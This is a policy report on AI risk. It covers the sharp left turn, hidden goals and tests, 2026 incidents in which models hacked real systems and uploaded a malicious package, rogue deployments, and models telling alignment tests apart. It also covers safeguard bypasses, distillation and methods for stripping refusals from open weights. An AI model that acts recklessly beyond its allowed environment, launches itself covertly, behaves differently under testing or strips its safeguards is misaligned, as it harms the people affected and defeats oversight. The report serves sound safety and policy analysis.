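Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a different kind of change, which he called the sharp left turn, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point start working across many new fields, while the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not carry over.

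Soares argued that an AI system gets corrective feedback when its beliefs are wrong, but not when its goals are. A system with a false belief about chemistry will see its experiments fail whatever it is trying to achieve, but one with slightly wrong goals may pursue them very competently without any such signal. Soares compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, and it gave them brains that turned out to be good at engineering and science. But it did not make them want as many descendants as possible, and they used contraception once they had invented it.

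In Bostrom's main scenario, the system has had bad goals all along and behaves well as a strategy. In Soares's scenario, the system may have behaved well without pretence, because its goals and its developers' wishes led to the same actions in every situation it had faced. In that case, even a perfect test for deception would find nothing before a sharp left turn.

Soares's argument depends on abilities spreading quickly from one field to others. If they spread gradually, developers can see good behaviour break down in one field and retrain the system before it becomes dangerous in others. A fast feedback loop in AI research would leave less time for such corrections. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed over the same question of whether progress would be abrupt or continuous.

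### Would clumsy failures come first?

The usual reply to Bostrom is that a system would not acquire bad goals and the skill to hide them at the same moment. Weaker systems would misbehave openly or make clumsy attempts to deceive people. In 2015 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this a "sordid stumble". If this reply is right, failures that do little damage would warn society.

The reply succeeds only if developers also recognise the failure and correct its cause. They may instead train away the behaviour they saw and leave the goal behind it unchanged, so that the next version looks better but is no safer.

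The events of 2026 provide a partial test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems outside the test environment during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes a similar incident at Meta, and Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems.

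These incidents support part of the early-warning reply, because models misbehaved openly before any catastrophe occurred and the companies disclosed it. But the incidents are evidence of recklessness, not of hidden goals, since the models were pursuing the tasks people had given them. They are also only weak evidence against hidden goals, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation has little reason to conceal anything.

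The cases resemble Soares's scenario slightly more, though on a much smaller scale. The models' hacking skills worked on real systems as well as simulated ones, but the models did not act with the caution that real systems call for.

In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents in use inside these companies plausibly had a motive to launch a small "rogue deployment" and could plausibly have done so. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that keeps running on its own without people's knowledge. If one happened while agents' ability to launch one was still minimal, it might be the clumsy failure that Goertzel expected, but a legislature could learn from it only if somebody detected it.

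Tests can reveal bad goals before they cause an incident, but METR reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their ability. This can make a passed alignment test weaker evidence of good goals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden bad goals, and that a model with good goals passes a test 95% of the time. If a model with bad goals passes only half the time, a pass lowers the probability of bad goals to about 5.5%. If it recognises the test and also passes 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 10%.

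A government that waits for misconduct before acting could therefore get useful warnings about reckless models but none about a model that behaves well until people can't stop it. Regulators could apply rules based on a model's abilities without knowing its goals, but they would still have to measure those abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

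## What can and cannot be withdrawn after a release

Abilities that are hard to measure are easy to misjudge, so companies and regulators will sometimes allow a release that they later regret. The cost of such a mistake depends on how much of it they can take back. People who call a release "irreversible" may mean any of four things:

1. Copies: can the developer or a government recall or switch off every working copy of the model?
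2. Safeguards: can the developer repair the protections on copies that people are already using?
3. Knowledge: can the developer stop others from learning how to build a similar model?
4. Harm: can anyone undo the damage that people have already done with the model?

The answers depend mainly on who has the weights:

| | Closed model | Stolen or leaked model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
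| Recall the copies? | Yes, within hours | Only if the thief has not passed them on | No, once people have downloaded them |
| Restore the safeguards? | Yes, for every user | Only on the developer's own service | Only for people who choose a safer version or host |
| Contain the knowledge? | Partly, for a limited time | Less, because weights reveal some of the methods | Hardly at all |
| Undo the harm? | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm |

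Whatever the type of release, withdrawing a model can only prevent further harm, not undo harm that has already happened. Some of that harm can be repaired by other means, such as a bank refunding stolen money, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again.

A spy agency that steals a model's weights may keep them to itself, because publishing them would also help its rivals. Few people could then misuse the model, and if the developer noticed the theft, investigators might in principle seize every copy. After a public leak, the copies are as hard to recall as those of an open-weight model. The leaked model may also have weaker safeguards than an open-weight one, because its developer did not expect to lose control of the weights and may have relied on protections outside them, such as Fable 5's handover to a weaker model.

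### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026), it did so late that evening, so the worldwide shutdown took less than seven hours.

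According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

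The developer of a closed model can withdraw every copy, repair the safeguards, and restore access if the withdrawal turns out to be a mistake. The shutdown did have a downside, since cyber-defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, but it ended when access returned.

The case also shows the limits of a shutdown. Users had access to the models for three days and kept whatever they had obtained. Anthropic tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot. If the exploit had been dangerous, people could still have produced it after Fable 5 was switched off by using other models, including some whose developers can't switch off downloaded copies.

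The government and the company also disagreed about when a recall is justified. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a widely used product. A government that can order a shutdown within hours needs a standard for deciding when to do so, and in June it had no agreed one.

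### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta had a much harder time with LLaMA. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the company offered the model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Several such links soon circulated, and CyberScoop reported that someone had asked Meta to add one to its LLaMA page on GitHub.

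People also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. One request (Meta, 2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a tool for downloading the weights. GitHub applied it to all 403 linked copies of the project. This was quick and thorough for copyright enforcement, but it did not affect the torrents or the copies people already had.

A model is almost impossible to recall after a few hundred downloads. Suppose each person who downloads it has only a 1% chance of keeping a copy and being willing to share it. The chance that at least one such copy exists is 63% after 100 downloads and over 99% after 500. A developer who uploads a model by accident might therefore be able to recall it if they act within minutes, but not if they wait a week.

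In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that open models like LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They also accepted that openness can help outsiders find and fix flaws. Most of the misuse they could point to was minor, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. LLaMA was too weak for its leak to show how much harm a dangerous model would do, but Meta could not recall the leaked copies. VentureBeat reported that summer that Meta was moving further towards open models.

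### Theft, distillation and imitation

A developer can withdraw a closed model only while its weights stay secret. A 2024 RAND report identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, and level 5 is for a company that a major state has made a priority target.

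Estimates of the leading companies' security levels are informal, because the companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. On either estimate, a well-resourced state could probably steal the weights of a frontier model if it tried hard enough.

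Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from its servers, by training a weaker model on its outputs. This is called distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many requests and fine-tunes the weaker one on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers during reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but usually forbid competitors to distil their models.

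In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which could pass for a busy customer's use. Banning accounts did not help much, because resellers replaced each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

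The original developer can't take back answers a rival has already collected, even by shutting down its service. Anthropic adds that a distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Fable 5's handover should prevent a rival from getting many finished exploits, but the campaigns sought general skill in programming and reasoning, which hacking also relies on.

It is much less clear how much the rivals gained. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that they saw no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry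 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Three US security agencies went further in a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop, calling distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The accusers have commercial or political reasons to stress copying. Anthropic's February report is the most specific, since the company traced the accounts through technical records, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the rival's model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios himself argued in April that distillation is a fragile foundation. He expected better detection to make distilled models less reliable. Distillation probably saves a capable rival time and money, but it does not let a developer without that capability build a frontier model.

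The methods for building a model are harder to protect than its weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents and its staff's memories. An employee can give away an important idea in a conversation or a conference talk. The researchers list 44 ways for methods to leak. They think companies can reduce the risk substantially, but that the strongest protection would require restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and perhaps government help.

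Other developers also find better methods on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that first cost $100 million in computation would cost about $35 million a year later and $12.5 million after two years.

When a company announces a result, rivals learn that the goal is achievable and worth funding, even if nothing else leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that models could solve much harder problems if reinforcement learning taught them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published its weights and a description of how it was trained. DeepSeek may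 already have been pursuing the idea, so this does not prove that o1 guided it. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, it warned defenders but also showed competitors what to aim for.

### Practical limits on using released weights

Nobody can recall a published model, but it can still become harder to use. The cost of hardware, removal from hosting sites, and the model becoming outdated can all limit its use.

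Hardware is an obstacle to running the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, takes up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. Using half a byte per weight reduces this to seven but loses some accuracy.

The hardware requirement stops most people from running such a model at home, but an attacker can rent the chips. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost about $8,000 a week, which an established criminal group could easily afford. Many companies also host popular open-weight models and charge by the token, so an attacker may not need to rent chips.

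Those companies can add filters, keep records and turn customers away, so a government could still use them as one way to intervene after publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work on published models, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on rented computing would hinder an attacker who needs a large model for weeks, but would do little against a state with its own data centres or a criminal who has broken into somebody else's.

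The hardware barrier also falls with time. About a week after the LLaMA leak, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop by compressing each weight to about half a byte. The largest models of 2026 are far too big to run on a laptop, but smaller models keep improving. Hardware will therefore probably delay individuals until a smaller model reaches the same ability, and well-funded groups by days at most.

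Removing a model from GitHub or Hugging Face reduces careless misuse, because casual users may not look elsewhere and companies that want to stay within the law will avoid the model. But a determined attacker needs only one surviving copy, and after the LLaMA leak anyone who could use BitTorrent could get one. Removal could delay such an attacker by hours, but could stop them only if it happened before anyone had saved the file.

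Old models fall out of use because better ones replace them. Hardly anyone, including attackers, has a reason to use LLaMA today. But the old model keeps all its abilities, and an attacker who switches to a stronger one is no less dangerous. If governments stopped the release of stronger models, the most dangerous model already in circulation would remain the best one available to attackers.

An old model becomes safer only when its targets become harder to attack. If software companies repair all the flaws it can find, it becomes much less useful for hacking, although it may find new flaws in code written later. These repairs could take months at a well-run company and many years for equipment that nobody updates, and no comparable repair exists for accurate advice about making a weapon.

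Open release is therefore irreversible where determined attackers are concerned, since they can keep a working copy indefinitely. The practical limits still reduce the number of people who can misuse the model. That has some value when the main worry is many unskilled criminals, but much less when one well-funded group could do most of the damage.

### Encryption in the 1990s

People who think controlling software is futile often point to encryption. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, made the comparison after the June shutdown, noting that the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s had generally failed.

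In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it without charges three years later. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so in 1997 PGP's developers shipped the source code out of the country on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a working program. The government gave up most of the restrictions in 2000.

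The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. Netscape sold a version of its web browser abroad with deliberately weakened encryption. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message encrypted this way. In 2015, after the law had changed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption. The controls thus failed to stop determined people from getting the software, and they left ordinary users less secure for years.

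This history supports the claim that nobody can recall published software, but it is a poor guide to whether controls can work before publication. A skilled programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, so a government would have had to watch everyone, whereas only a few companies can afford to build a frontier model. The failure of encryption controls also turned out well because strong encryption mainly protects people and now secures online banking and private messages, but the same might not be true if controls failed on a model that builds attacks.

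### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency developed for a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software, is a closer match for the danger. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Six weeks later, the NotPetya attack used the same exploit and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

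Nobody could recall EternalBlue after it leaked, but any organisation could make itself immune by installing the patch. Most of the harm therefore came from slow updates rather than from the leak alone. Even WannaCry's victims had had 59 days to install it. If defenders could neutralise an AI model's abilities in the same way, an irreversible release would be dangerous mainly until they did so.

The comparison fails because EternalBlue attacked one flaw, while a capable model can look for new ones. Fixing a flaw blocks one possible attack but doesn't stop the model from finding others. In another respect, the comparison makes models look too dangerous. EternalBlue was a finished weapon that took almost no resources to reuse, while a model needs computing power and may fail. Defenders can also use the model to find flaws before attackers do, which makes it more useful to them than an exploit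 for one known flaw.

The comparison also does not hold in biology, where the closest equivalent to a repair is a vaccine or a treatment. Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than any before them, but the first authorisation in the United States still came eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

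## Can a dangerous ability be removed from a model for good?

Nobody can recall a published model, so its developer has to make it safe before publishing it. The developer can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, or can make it unable to carry them out.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities intact beneath a thin "wrapper". Anyone who has the weights can remove trained refusals cheaply, as Llama 2 showed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to a copy of gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight model. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests.

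Only one person has to do this work, because others can download the altered copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Fewer people can therefore make the first altered copy of such a model, but anyone who has a copy can still share it.

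Making a model unable to help would be much better, but it can't be strictly permanent, because anyone with the weights can keep training the model. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can change how much effort that takes. Researchers call this tamper resistance and measure it in dollars, tokens of training text, or fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

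### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is an attempt to erase one subject from a finished model. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights so that text about the subject produces meaningless activity inside the network, while other text produces the same activity as before. A related method, circuit breaking, also scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text.

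In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested RMU using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained small models on web text with most medical documents removed, then applied RMU to some of the models. RMU seemed to work very well in the largest, which had about a billion parameters. It left that model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions 4.69 higher than an ordinary model's. Removing the documents alone raised the loss by 1.27.

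The researchers then fine-tuned both models on medical articles. The model without RMU needed about 100,000 tokens to predict medical text as well as an ordinary model, and the model with RMU needed about 150,000, roughly the length of a novel. RMU had mostly hidden the model's medical knowledge. Of the four methods in the study, RMU made the billion-parameter model appear to know the least about medicine, so a regulator who tested only the released version would have ranked RMU first. But it was also the second easiest method to undo.

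Circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the erased subject. An attacker therefore doesn't need dangerous text to restore the ability, and a company could restore it by accident while adapting the model for its own business.

### Training for tamper resistance

Unlike ordinary unlearning, tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the model for later attacks. In one common approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model to restore the unwanted ability, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.

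The inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the models, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units, since a single step can use 16 or more examples. But AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimates that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat such methods.

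One reason for the failures is that each method trains against a narrow set of attacks. The developer must choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then study the finished model and try a different attack. Methods that resist attack for longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

O'Brien and colleagues chose not to test TAR, one of the best-known methods, because earlier tests had found that it was delicate and needed a lot of computing power. They instead combined circuit breaking with a related method that trains the model while disturbing its internal activity. The combination did about as well overall as circuit breaking alone.

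### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes dangerous material before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A simple program searched every document for terms related to biological threats. Documents with two or more such terms went to a small AI classifier, which judged whether they were really about the subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the program flagged, about 8 to 9% of the total.

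The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, when guessing should score 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version that never shows the model the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

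The researchers then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text similar to what they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose defences were added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

Filtering probably has to be thorough. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had trained on the full data. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology. If a fact appears in many documents, a model can presumably still learn it from half of them.

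O'Brien and colleagues concede that even 10,000 steps is a small obstacle in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the tokens used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding suitable text. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands, but they also need good material on the missing subject. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to build, even though they cover only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. An attacker who had to pay that much would spend thousands of times more on text than on computing.

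Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the missing material is easy to get. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. The researchers trained such models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins while leaving other proteins almost unaffected. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

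Filtering is still the best of these remedies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, calls filtering the safer option as long as safeguards added after training remain weak. Filtering protects most when the missing knowledge is rare and hard to assemble.

### Going further than filtering

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make models worse at answering questions about biological threats than if they had never learned about the subject. They added documents with false information about it to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

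Glarou and Jaggi had more success with suppression during pre-training. They filtered out most medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Undoing this in the billion-parameter model took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. In a model about a ninth of the size, the ratio was only 3. If the ratio keeps growing with model size, suppression could become a serious obstacle in frontier models, but we can't infer that from models this small. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the billion-parameter model, so an attacker would need little extra training to undo the suppression.

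### Information supplied from outside

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the supplied text.

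This weakness matters because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That is only partly reassuring, since a novice may not know what to look for or how to use what they find. A filtered model might have the same trouble, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject can use sources on it as well as models that have it.

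The developer of a closed model can make use of this weakness. It could filter the model's training data, then connect the model to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. After an open release, any user can connect the model to such a library.

### Testing the worst version

Testing a model as released gives little indication of what others could turn it into, so OpenAI deliberately made a more dangerous version of gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology and hacking.

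One of the biology tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and using a web browser. The extra training barely helped with hacking. No version of the model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints, and neither did OpenAI's closed model o3.

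Overall, the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its own "High" danger threshold. The altered model was slightly better at biology than the open-weight models people could already download. OpenAI concluded releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and released it.

The worst version of an open-weight model is the right one to test because attackers choose which version to use, and someone else may already have made and shared a dangerous one. A closed model reaches every customer with the same safeguards, so it makes sense to test it with those safeguards in place.

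"Worst" has to mean the worst that somebody could make within a certain budget. An attacker with unlimited money could make any model dangerous, but could also build a new one without needing the release. The test should therefore cover changes that cost far less than starting from scratch. A budget of millions of dollars is a demanding standard. By comparison, the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost around $50 a run.

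Even a well-funded test shows only what the testers managed to achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple supporting software, and they did not try adding back the filtered biology documents. An attacker can also use methods invented years after the release. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, which would leave some room for such errors.

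AISI calls worst-case testing a crucial step before an open release, but it is rare. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of such fine-tuning before release.

### What Moonshot's filtering bought

In October 2026, Moonshot applied filtering to one of the strongest open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the text and practice tasks it used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

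Moonshot compared the released model with a similar one trained without these cuts. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cut matters more if an attack needs several exploits in a row. Treating the scores as the chance of success on each flaw, and assuming that failures are independent, gives these results:

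| Exploits needed in a row | K3.1 Pro without filtering | K3.1 Pro as released | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 81% | 33% |
| 3 | 74% | 53% | 4% |
| 5 | 61% | 35% | 0.4% |

Filtering nearly halves the success rate on the longest chain, but the released model is still far more dangerous than its predecessor. Filtering also barely hinders an attacker who can retry. With two independent attempts at each flaw, the released model would succeed 96% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model does on its first attempt.

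Filtering set K3.1 Pro back by only a few weeks of progress. Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and filtering removed about a sixth of that rise. K3 was already public in July, so the full rise would have taken about three months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later test in which the released model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

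The cut did reduce K3.1 Pro's marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score and the released version does not, so on this test it gives attackers nothing they could not already download. But Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each one adds very little.

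These scores also measure the model as released, so they don't show how much further training it would take to restore the missing skill. By the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, that amount of training matters more than the scores.

### Facts and skills

Moonshot's result may have been modest because filtering the new training material could not remove what K3 had already learned. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so the filtering was a weaker intervention than training a filtered model from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

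However, that does not explain why the score rose from 33% to 81% while Moonshot was keeping hacking material out. Most likely, the model became a much better programmer. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves and keep correcting its own attempts, which are the same skills it needs to repair ordinary software.

The gpt-oss tests also support this. Adding hacking practice barely helped the model, and Wallace and colleagues found that it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. If general skill limits a model's hacking, adding or removing hacking examples will make little difference.

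Kimi K3 is some evidence against this view. It did well on general tests but was much weaker at exploits than leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from Claude's answers, which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, a lack of examples can limit a model's hacking ability for a time. But this explanation depends on the disputed claim that Moonshot distilled Claude, and K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within months.

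Specialised facts are easier to keep out of a model than general tendencies or skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge because only a small share of documents contain it. They don't expect it to work for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no particular facts. A model can't work out the result of an experiment it has never read about just from a general ability to reason about biology. In hacking, by contrast, a model can often discover what it needs by running a program and watching what happens. An attacker could use the same feedback to train a filtered model without collecting rare documents.

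Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems for the safety of open-weight models. One is whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. They also ask whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from data that a filter would approve, how to make unlearning withstand tampering, and how to stop a model from using harmful information it finds elsewhere. They write that it is unclear whether developers can even make models tamper-resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

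Filtering therefore looks more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, which is the more immediate danger from current models. A developer who wants to publish a model that is bad at hacking may also have to make it worse at programming, and programming is one of the main reasons people download these models.

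## How long until others have the same ability, and what defenders can do with the time

Developers can't recall a model once its weights are published, and they have had little success making one that is good at programming but bad at hacking. Defenders therefore depend on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, most attackers can use the ability only through a company that can watch what they do and close their accounts.

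To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers give the same tests to an open-weight model and a series of older closed models. They find the earliest closed model that did about as well, then count the time between the two releases.

### AISI's estimate for hacking

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both ends of the new range come from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

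DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking.

The evidence that the lag has narrowed is fairly weak, because AISI published results for only two models and has only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

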